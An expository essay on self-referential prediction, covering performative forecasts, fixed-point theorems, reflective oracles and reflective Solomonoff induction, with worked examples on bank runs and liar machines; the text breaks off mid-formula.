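# Reflective oracles and logical inductors as formal models of self-referential prediction

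## What goes wrong when a predictor is asked about its own output?

Self-referential prediction means forecasting an event that depends on the forecast. Publishing such a forecast can make it false, even if the forecaster reasoned correctly about the world. Economic forecasts move market prices, election polls change who turns out to vote, and a traffic service that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it. The same problem arises in logic and computer science, where a program can take a prediction of its own output as input and act on it.

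Two mathematical constructions from the mid-2010s give consistent answers to questions about a predictor's own output. A reflective oracle is an idealised randomising device that programs can consult about the output of programs that consult the same device. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets daily prices on mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own prices, so that no efficient betting strategy with bounded losses can make unbounded profits against it. Both rest on an older idea about fixed points, which the example of a small bank can illustrate.

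### A bank that reacts to its forecast

The bank has three depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw. A forecaster publishes a probability p that it will fail. Each depositor reads the forecast and then withdraws with probability p, independently of the others. All three withdraw with probability p³, and exactly two withdraw with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the bank fails with probability

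f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

This f is the reaction function, which gives the probability of the event once the forecaster publishes p. A published forecast of 0.3 produces a failure probability of 0.216, and a forecast of 0.7 produces 0.784. Both forecasts are wrong, and more research into the bank would not have corrected them.

A forecast that is still correct after the forecaster announces it is a fixed point, a p with f(p) = p. For the bank, the equation factorises into p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which gives 0, 1/2 and 1. Nobody withdraws if the announced probability of failure is 0, and everybody does if it is 1. The fixed point at 1/2 is unstable. If the forecaster starts at 0.4 and keeps replacing the forecast with the probability it would produce, the forecast falls to 0.352, then 0.284, then 0.197, and eventually approaches 0. Starting from 0.6, it approaches 1.

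Other events become less likely when they are forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam, so that a forecast of p makes the probability of a jam f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.9 then produces a probability of 0.1, and the only fixed point is 1/2. Repeatedly correcting the forecast never reaches that point, because the forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the two patterns to "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. He gives bank runs as an example of a world of trackers and traffic jams as an example of a world of hermits.

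Many reactions are milder than either. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models two of them, starting from the probability p₀ that the event would have without the forecast. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast p, so that f(p) = αp + (1 − α)p₀. As long as α is below 1, the only fixed point is p₀, so the forecaster can publish what it already believed. Under "reversion", a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the polls convince them she has already won. The probability moves from p₀ towards 1/2, with weight 4(p − 1/2)² on 1/2. If p₀ is 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the true probability to about 0.64, and the only forecast that is still correct once published is about 0.78. So even when there is only one correct public forecast, it can differ considerably from the correct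 private one.

### Why a yes-or-no predictor fails

A predictor that can answer only yes or no, without giving probabilities, cannot correctly forecast whether the road will jam. If it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road stays clear, but if it predicts a clear road, enough drivers take it to cause a jam. A more powerful predictor would also fail, because drivers would make either answer false.

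Let P be any procedure that takes the text of a program and returns 1 or 0 as its prediction of that program's output. Suppose a program D submits its own text to P, waits for the answer, and returns the opposite. Then P either is wrong about D or never answers, however much computing power or information it has. This technique is called diagonalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) credits it to Georg Cantor, who used it in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. D is a mechanical version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

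For the argument to work, D must have access to its own text. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible. For any computable procedure that takes a program text as one of its inputs, there is a program that behaves exactly as the procedure does when given that program's own text. The usual construction stores a description of one half of the program in the other half, so the program can rebuild its full text when it runs.

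A small change to D creates the opposite problem. The program T submits its own text to P and returns whatever P returns. Either answer from P is then correct, and nothing about T favours one over the other. The corresponding sentence in logic is the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", which leads to no contradiction. T leaves a yes-or-no predictor with two consistent answers, as in the bank example, while D leaves it with none, as in the road example.

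The predictor cannot avoid these problems by running the program and watching what it does. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains why with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each simulates the other in order to respond to its choice, the first player's simulation of the second contains a simulation of the first, and so on, so neither program ever halts. Even if both could predict correctly without simulating, no pair of definite choices would be a best response for both players. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, does not help either. A player that consults the oracle is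 no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle cannot in general predict it.

The standard solution in game theory is to let each player randomise. In Matching Pennies, if each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy. Randomising also solves the problem in the road example.

### Why probabilities help, and when they don't

Suppose that f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the resulting probability. Because f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the gap f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. By the intermediate value theorem, the gap must equal zero somewhere, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present the argument as a drawing exercise in which any line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting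 the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal.

A forecaster might publish failure probabilities for ten banks at once, where each published number affects all ten banks' chances of failing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous function from a closed cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. So if the banks' chances of failing depend continuously on the published numbers, some list of ten forecasts stays correct after publication.

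This argument requires the reaction function to be continuous. A modified D could request the probability that its own output is 1, then return 1 if that probability is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Its reaction function is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upward, so it jumps over the diagonal without meeting it, and no forecast is correct. Replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities therefore doesn't help against a program that can compare the probability with a sharp threshold. Reflective oracles handle such programs by randomising the result of the comparison itself.

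Only downward jumps can leave f without a fixed point. If all three depositors withdraw whenever the forecast exceeds 0.4 and stay put otherwise, f jumps from 0 to 1, but 0 and 1 are still fixed points. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, an f that never decreases always has a fixed point, even if it is discontinuous. Continuity is therefore needed to guarantee a fixed point when a forecast is self-defeating, but not when it is self-fulfilling.

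### The 1954 results

Economists reached this mathematics through a dispute about economic forecasting. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that such forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that an authoritative published forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. If the forecaster adjusted for that reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

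Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper that year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, and the published forecast P influences that expectation, so the eventual price is a function R(P) of the forecast. Simon studied elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (the underdog effect). In both settings, if the reaction is continuous and the quantities stay within bounds, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some forecast satisfies R(P) = P and so remains correct after it is published.

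The forecaster has to solve for the fixed point before announcing anything, because correcting published forecasts may never lead to it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to claim that these corrections eventually settle down, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misread it. The road example shows why they were right, since its corrections never converge, yet a forecast of 1/2 is correct the first time anyone publishes it.

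Palacio-Vera points out that a public forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that a different degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani were therefore too optimistic when they concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction, which means predicting what will happen when nobody hears the forecast. In the bank example, if depositors discount the forecast and withdraw with probability p/2, the reaction function becomes 0.75p² − 0.25p³, whose only fixed point between 0 and 1 is 0. A run is then no longer self-fulfilling, and if a forecaster overestimated its credibility and announced certain failure, the bank would fail only half the time.

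*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics also consider the continuity assumption false to social life and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. This seems too strong for forecasts of probabilities. Each depositor either withdraws or does not, but the probability that the bank fails still varies smoothly with p. The objection is stronger where many people act on the same sharp threshold, or where a single program acts on one. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a different limit. In markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

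An existence proof does not show how to find the forecast. When the forecast is a single number and f is known, the forecaster can close in on a crossing by repeatedly halving the interval. When f is unknown, the forecaster can only publish forecasts and observe what follows. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient algorithm can still learn a predictor whose forecasts match outcomes on average, without any continuity assumption. This is possible because the predictor may randomise and only has to pass a chosen collection of statistical tests comparing its forecasts with outcomes. For example, if a predictor facing the modified D publishes 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half, its average forecast is almost exactly 1/2, and D returns 1 half the time. Each single forecast is still badly wrong, because D always returns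 1 after 0.499 and 0 after 0.5. A test fine enough to separate the two numbers would detect these errors.

### Which consistent answer?

The 1954 papers do not settle which answer a predictor gives when more than one is consistent. The road has only one consistent forecast, but the bank has one that leaves it standing and another that destroys it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes of self-consistency that "its trouble is not existence but multiplicity". His example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the oracle announced it, with nothing in her question to favour one over the others.

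A selection rule is whatever determines which fixed point the predictor reports, whether or not anyone designed it. Repeated correction is one such rule. In the bank example, it leads to 0 from any starting forecast below 1/2 and to 1 from any above. Accuracy, in the sense of matching frequencies, cannot select among the fixed points because they all have it. Perdomo shows that a predictor can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of their variation. A forecast of 1/2 for the bank is an example. It is exactly right as a probability but does not distinguish banks that will fail from those that won't, although a forecast of 0 or 1 would have made the outcome certain.

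One could try to avoid the choice by asking the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read the answer knows that somebody read it. This is a good objection whenever the reader wants to know what will actually happen.

### Scores, interventions and evidence

People usually encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The quadratic score, for example, gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, where p is the reported probability. If the event has probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest at p = q, so the honest report scores best. When the outcome depends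 on the report, q becomes f(p), where f is called the reaction function, and the forecaster can influence both terms. An honest report is then no longer guaranteed to score best. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule (one that only the true probability optimises), there are reaction functions whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast.

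What a forecaster expects to follow from a forecast also depends on whether it intervenes on the forecast or conditions on it. Intervening means asking what would happen if someone set the forecast to p from outside, written do(forecast = p). Fallenstein and colleagues describe intervening on an agent's action as replacing the output signal of its decision-making component and simulating what follows. Conditioning means asking what is likely given that the forecast is p, including what this reveals about the forecast's causes. Suppose half of all banks hold bad loans and fail, the other half survive, and depositors never read forecasts. A forecaster that has inspected the books publishes 0.9 for the bad banks and 0.1 for the good ones. Given that the forecast is 0.9, failure is certain. Under do(forecast = 0.9), the probability of failure stays at 1/2, because changing a number that nobody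 reads does not change the loans. In the three-depositor bank, the two calculations agree because the forecast affects the depositors and carries no other information about them.

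## How does a reflective oracle answer questions about machines that consult it?

The modified program D defeats every forecast because it receives an exact probability and compares it with 1/2. A reflective oracle instead makes the comparison itself and returns only the result. When the two numbers are equal, it may answer at random.

### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues define the oracle for programs that have two special instructions. One flips a coin with any rational bias, and the other calls the oracle O. A call submits a query, which consists of a machine M and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Suppose for now that M always halts and outputs either 0 or 1. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

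- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O(M, p) is certain to return 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O(M, p) is certain to return 0.

If the probability equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 1, return 0, or randomise with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query. An oracle therefore amounts to an infinite table that lists, for each query, the probability of returning 1.

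The definition is circular because M may itself call O. The table determines how the machines behave, which in turn restricts what the table may contain. A call takes a single step, however long M would run, so two machines can consult the oracle about each other without simulating each other endlessly, as happens in Matching Pennies. The definition needs a proof that some table meets all the conditions at once.

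### The liar machine

Let L be the machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite:

L() = 1 − O(L, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, L would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time and x would be 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time and x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. L then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which equals the query's threshold, so the oracle is free to randomise. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer yes to this query with probability 1/2.

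For other machines, the oracle's coin may need to be biased. Suppose a machine asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.9 and returns the opposite of the answer. By the same argument, it must output 1 with probability exactly 0.9, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.1. When a machine's output probability equals the threshold it asks about, the oracle answers yes with whatever probability keeps the two equal, so the frequency of yes answers is not an estimate of the output probability.

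Randomising at equality fills the gap in D's reaction function with a vertical segment that joins the two ends of the jump and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

D might try to find its exact probability of returning 1 by binary search, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Suppose it stops after ten queries, takes the midpoint of the remaining interval as its estimate, and returns 1 if the estimate is below 1/2. The first answer determines which side of 1/2 the estimate falls on, so D behaves like the liar machine, and the other nine queries don't affect its output. It returns 1 half the time. Its estimate is within 0.001 of the true probability on every run, but the oracle's first answer is a coin flip, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

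### Why such an oracle exists

One can solve for the oracle's answers about a single machine by hand, but there are infinitely many machines, and any of them can query the oracle about any other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to solve for all the answers together.

The proof begins with two functions. The function query(M, p) is a candidate for the probability that the oracle answers yes to (M, p), and eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M outputs 1. Their values start as arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1 and need not be consistent with each other. Each pair (query, eval) is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube. The cube is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its points, and it is compact if convergence means that each coordinate converges separately.

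The next step is to specify which pairs (query′, eval′) count as corrections of a given pair (query, eval). In a correction, query′ applies the definition of reflectivity to the old eval, so query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

The corrected eval′ looks one step of computation ahead and treats the state of M after that step as a new machine N:

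- If the step is deterministic, eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M calls the oracle, the same average applies, with the old query value as the probability of the branch that follows a yes.
- If M halts with output 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that output.

A pair that is one of its own corrections is a fixed point. At a fixed point, the oracle's answers fit how the machines behave when run with those answers. For the liar machine, leaving out the bookkeeping steps, the corrections of a pair (x, e) are the pairs (x′, 1 − x), where x′ is 1 if e is above 1/2, 0 if e is below 1/2, and free if e equals 1/2. The only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2).

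A pair can have many corrections, so the rule that assigns corrections to pairs is a correspondence, which maps each point to a set of points. Brouwer's theorem applies only to functions that map each point to a single point, but Kakutani's theorem extends it to correspondences. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if every pair has a nonempty, closed and convex set of corrections and the correspondence has a closed graph.

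The sets meet the requirement because the rules restrict each coordinate separately, either to a single number or to the whole interval from 0 to 1. A correction therefore always exists, each set includes its own boundary, and the average of two corrections is also a correction. The proof needs randomisation for this last property. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at a tie, the only permitted values would be 0 and 1. That set is not convex, and the liar machine would have no fixed point.

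The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of pairs and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit of the pairs. This holds for eval′ because its formulas use only sums and products, which are continuous. For query′, suppose that the limit of eval(M) is above p. Then eval(M) is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on, and its limit is 1. The same reasoning covers limits below p. If the limit equals p, every value of query′ is permitted, so the condition holds automatically. This freedom is necessary because the limit of query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) approaches p from above and 0 if it approaches from below.

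Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, at which eval satisfies the one-step equations. Induction on the number of steps connects these values to what the machines do, by showing that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0. If M always halts with one of these outputs, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1.

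The proof also yields a stronger result. For any choice of answers to some of the queries, there is an oracle that gives those answers and is reflective on the rest.

This argument gives no method for finding the answers. Fallenstein and colleagues give an elementary method for a finite set of queries, provided that the machines ask only about queries in the set and make a limited number of calls. They turn the queries into a game with one main player per query. The player for the query (M, p) gets a utility equal to the probability that M outputs 1 if it chooses 1, and a utility of p if it chooses 0, so its best choice is the answer that a reflective oracle must give. Further players copy the main players' strategies, which allows for machines that make the same call several times. Any algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only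 its own, also finds the oracle's answers.

### Machines that never halt

No program can determine in general whether a machine halts, so a useful oracle must cover machines that may run forever. The stronger definition keeps the first condition but changes the second to require that the oracle answer no if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. The existence proof supplies a number eval(M) between 0.3 and 0.5 at which the answers switch. If that number is 0.42, the oracle treats M as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.58, which assigns 0.12 of the missing probability to output 1 and 0.08 to output 0.

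This assignment is called the completion of M. M does not determine how the missing probability is divided, and a machine that always runs forever can have any completed probability from 0 to 1. But for a given oracle, every machine that asks about M gets answers based on the same completion.

The looser definition used by Leike and colleagues permits any pattern of answers between 0.3 and 0.5. A binary search can then end at a different number each time, so they take the average end point as the completed probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) requires a single switching point, so every search converges to the same number. Its definition also extends to machines with more than two possible outputs.

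A machine can sample from the completed distribution of M without running M. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives the procedure. The machine flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer for the threshold 1/2. On tails, it uses that answer to move the threshold to 1/4 or 3/4, and repeats. If the oracle's answers switch at a single point q, the successive answers are the binary digits of q, and the machine returns the k-th digit with probability 1/2^k. It therefore outputs 1 with probability exactly q, and it halts with probability 1.

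The three-depositor bank can be written as a machine B that uses this sampler. B draws three samples from its own completed distribution, one for each depositor, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. B would never finish if it had to run itself to get the samples. With the oracle it halts, and reflectivity requires q to be one of the bank's three fixed points. Different reflective oracles can give different fixed points.

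### How hard the oracle is to compute

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can take any query and produce a sequence of estimates that converges to the probability that the oracle answers yes. One can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, but there is no general way to tell how close that estimate is.

The program searches through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries on a list a probability of answering yes, rounded to a multiple of 1/2^k. The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps and discards any probability that depends on longer runs, later queries or the rounding, which can only lower the calculated chance of each output. If a machine's remaining runs output 1 with probability above the query's threshold p, but the partial oracle does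 not answer yes with certainty, then no refinement of that partial oracle can correct the error.

When the program finds such a fault, it backtracks; otherwise it moves on to stage k + 1. Each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions, so the program returns to any stage only finitely many times, and its choices eventually settle. The search depends on the existence theorem, which guarantees that some sequence of choices can continue forever.

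No reflective oracle is computable in the stricter sense that a program could calculate the probability of a yes to any requested accuracy. If one were, a machine C could calculate the probability of a yes to the query (C, 1/2) to within 1/3, then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. C flips no coins and never calls the oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer to the query must be certain too. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to identify that answer, so C outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because the answer it receives from the oracle is random, which makes its output random too.

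Randomising at equality also makes the oracle's answers less informative. A yes shows only that the probability is at least p, and no number of repeated yes answers proves that it is strictly greater. This can keep the oracle from revealing whether a program halts. For any ordinary program h, let H be the machine that picks a positive integer n with probability (1/2)^n, runs h for n steps, and outputs 1 if h has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If h ever stops, H outputs 1 with positive probability, so the oracle must answer yes when asked whether that probability exceeds 0. If h never stops, the probability is exactly 0, which equals the threshold, so the oracle may still answer yes.

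Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide halting with whichever reflective oracle it is given. Such a machine could calculate the answers of the limit-computable oracle, which would make C possible. This result applies only to methods that assume nothing about the oracle except that it is reflective. An individual reflective oracle could still answer no to (H, 0) exactly when h runs forever. Since H makes no oracle calls, we can fix those answers in advance without breaking any condition, and the existence theorem guarantees that the rest of the table can be filled in. Someone who knew they had that oracle could use it to decide halting.

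Limit computability is far from a usable algorithm. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an agent built on a reflective oracle. The paper lists as an advantage that the agent can be approximated by a program that can be stopped at any time, but identifies the agent's unlimited computation as the one serious limitation. Fallenstein and colleagues concede that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

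### A predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class

The oracle's main use in prediction is to repair Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over all the programs that might be generating the sequence. A program's starting weight roughly halves with each extra bit of length, and Bayes's rule updates the weights as the bits arrive. If one of these programs generates the sequence, the forecasts converge to that program's probabilities.

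The predictor is outside its own hypothesis class because it averages over programs that may run forever, which makes its forecasts harder to compute than the hypotheses. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an ordinary deterministic oracle does not help, because it makes the hypotheses more powerful but also makes the forecasts harder to compute. A world that contains the predictor can therefore lie outside the hypothesis class. If such a world always outputs the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, however much data it has seen.

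With a reflective oracle O, the hypotheses are machines that may call O, and O completes the forecasts of those that may not halt. Any machine that can call O can use binary search to find each hypothesis's forecast to any accuracy, and can then take a weighted average of them. The predictor is therefore a machine that calls O, just as its hypotheses may. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this change as replacing an infinite hierarchy of oracles with one.

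Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor build this predictor by rejection sampling. It draws a machine at random according to the initial weights and calculates the probability that this machine would have produced the bits seen so far. It accepts the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. The accepted machine supplies the next bit. Fallenstein and colleagues state that the predictor's forecasts converge to the correct probabilities in any environment that a machine with the oracle can compute, including environments that call the predictor.

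The method needs initial weights that a program can calculate to any accuracy. The usual weights depend on the length of a hypothesis's shortest description, but a program can approximate them only from below. Bayes's rule then divides one such quantity by another, and lower bounds on both do not give a lower bound on the ratio. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem with a machine that can read its own code. The machine queries the oracle for the machine's own completed probability of the bits so far and uses that as the denominator. The resulting predictor belongs to the class and gives every finite string at least as much probability as the weighted average does.

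In the contrarian world, let E be the hypothesis that asks the oracle whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite bit. Suppose E is true and starts with a weight of 0.1, while the other hypotheses together keep giving 1 a probability of 0.3. If E is certain to output 1, the predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. This is below 1/2, so E does output 1. Observing this 1 raises E's weight to 0.27. The next forecast is 0.49, so E outputs 1 again and its weight rises to 0.55.

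Now no definite answer from the oracle is consistent. If E were certain to output 1, the forecast would be 0.69 and E would have to output 0. If E were certain to output 0, the forecast would be 0.13 and E would have to output 1. So the forecast must be exactly 1/2, which requires E to output 1 with probability 0.66, and the oracle randomises its answer to produce that probability. The forecast is still wrong by 0.16, but this error disappears as E's weight approaches 1, because E's probability of outputting 1 then approaches 1/2.

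### Competing with revisions of its own forecasts

Kusum asks what else follows once a predictor belongs to its own class. The answer starts with a property called dominance: if the shortest description of a hypothesis is K bits long, the predictor gives every finite string at least 2^−K times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Suppose each forecaster is penalized by −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. Then, on a sequence of any length, the predictor's total penalty exceeds the hypothesis's by at most K bits.

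Kusum then proves a closure property. The class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts. One such hypothesis moves every forecast a tenth of the way towards 1/2, and another copies the predictor except after three 0s in a row. A computable revision of the predictor that takes k bits to describe can therefore gain at most k + C bits on it in total, where the constant C is the same for all revisions. If k + C were 100, a revision could improve the forecasts by an average of 0.01 bits each for at most 10,000 forecasts. The bound guarantees that the gain from correcting a systematic error eventually stops, but because the value of C is unknown, it doesn't show when.

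The revising program uses approximations of the forecasts, which can be arbitrarily precise but never exact. It cannot determine whether a forecast is exactly 1/2, so its revisions must vary continuously with the forecasts. A hypothesis that reacts to a sharp threshold can be in the class only if, like E, it calls the oracle, which may return a random answer when the forecast equals the threshold.

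The converse question is whether the predictor's forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Kusum constructs a dominant predictor whose forecasts do. It stores the forecasts of all the hypotheses in its own forecasts for certain histories, each a run of 1s followed by a 0. An actual sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the storage distorts at most one forecast made along that sequence. Whether the original predictor has the same property remains open.

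Closure has a more practical consequence for rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, although a normalised version succeeds. In their counterexample, the odd bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts.

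The reflective predictor always learns the rule on even bits. By closure, the class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor on odd bits. This hypothesis incurs the same penalty as the predictor on odd bits and none on even bits, so their totals differ by the predictor's total penalty on even bits. By dominance, that difference is at most k + C. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its penalty is at least one bit, so this can happen at most k + C times. Because its total penalty on even bits is bounded, its probability for the correct even bit converges to 1, whatever the odd bits are.

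Kusum extends the argument to rules that only place the next bit's probability between a lower and an upper bound. If a process respects the bounds, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted intervals, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about 0.35(k + C). If k + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that fall outside their intervals by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

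### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of about 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Kusum proves a version of this for the reflective predictor on every sequence, whatever its source. The result applies to any interval of probabilities, with less weight given to forecasts near the interval's ends. If the total weight of the forecasts in the interval grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s among the corresponding outcomes ends up in the interval or arbitrarily close to it.

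The proof shows that if the predictor were miscalibrated, a revised version would outperform it. Suppose 1s followed 80 per cent of the forecasts near 0.7. A hypothesis that copied the predictor but slightly raised those forecasts would outperform it by a margin that grew without limit, contradicting dominance.

In the general case, let p be the forecast, w(p) its weight and x the bit that occurs. The hypothesis multiplies the predictor's probability for x by 1 + y·w(p)·(x − p), where y is a small nonzero number. By dominance, the absolute value of the weighted average error is then less than A/(|y|W) + |y|, where W is the total weight so far and A depends on y but not on W. The first term goes to 0 as W grows, and y can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the average error converges to 0.

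This guarantee holds even when D is repeated forever, which produces a sequence where each bit is 1 if the predictor's exact forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No hypothesis in the class generates this sequence. If one did, the predictor would learn it, but the predictor never gives the bit that occurs a probability above 1/2. Calibration still restricts the forecasts. A 0 follows every forecast above 0.51 and a 1 follows every forecast below 0.49, so the predictor would be miscalibrated if it kept making either kind. The same argument works for any two numbers on either side of 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2. Each forecast is still badly wrong about a bit that its own value determines.

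## Why does a reflective oracle leave the choice among consistent answers open?

The liar machine reverses whatever the oracle answers about it, and every reflective oracle must answer about it in the same way. For a machine that repeats the oracle's answer, more than one way of answering is consistent. This machine is a probabilistic relative of the program T, which returned its predictor's verdict and so made either verdict true.

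### A machine that repeats the oracle's answer

Let M be the machine that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and returns the answer:

M() = O(M, 1/2).

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes. M outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes, so x is also the probability that M outputs 1. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes every time, so x must be 1. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no every time, so x must be 0. If x is exactly 1/2, it equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability, including 1/2. The only consistent values of x are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1.

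So far this concerns one entry in an infinite table. The oracle must also be right about every other machine, including machines that ask about M, and one might hope that these further conditions rule out two of the three values. They don't. Part (ii) of the existence theorem that Fallenstein and colleagues prove lets us fix the answers to some queries and make the oracle reflective on all the rest. They do not discuss M, but applying the theorem to it takes three steps:

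1. Choose x from 0, 1/2 and 1, and fix the probability of a yes to (M, 1/2) at x.
2. The theorem supplies an oracle that has this value and is reflective on every query except possibly (M, 1/2).
3. M makes no other call, so it outputs 1 with probability x whatever the rest of the table contains. Since x is one of the three consistent values, the oracle meets the condition for (M, 1/2) as well.

The resulting oracle is reflective on every query. If x were 0.7, the theorem would still supply an oracle at step 2, but step 3 would fail and the table would contain one wrong entry.

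The same argument applies to the machine B, which simulates the three-depositor bank. B queries the oracle only about itself, so we can fix all the answers about B to match a failure probability of 0, 1/2 or 1 and then fill in the oracle's other answers. The bank is therefore safe under one reflective oracle and certain to fail under another, and each oracle's answers are correct when B uses that oracle.

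Wyeth and colleagues state more generally that if a group of machines ask only about one another, any consistent answers within the group extend to a complete reflective oracle, much as a linearly independent set of vectors extends to a basis. Separate groups therefore don't constrain each other. Suppose we make copies of M that differ only in an unused line of code, each asking about itself. Ten copies allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of values, and an infinite list of copies allows uncountably many. There are only countably many programs, so most reflective oracles are not even limit computable.

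Two copies of M that do the same thing but are written differently can also get opposite answers from the same oracle. The oracle assigns answers to program texts, and the definition doesn't require equivalent programs to get the same answer. If a forecaster tidied up the code for B without changing the rule the depositors follow, a bank that would have survived could fail.

### Every equilibrium has an oracle

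Game theorists know this problem well, because many games have several Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the connection is exact. Their agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It has a machine E that simulates the consequences of each action and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

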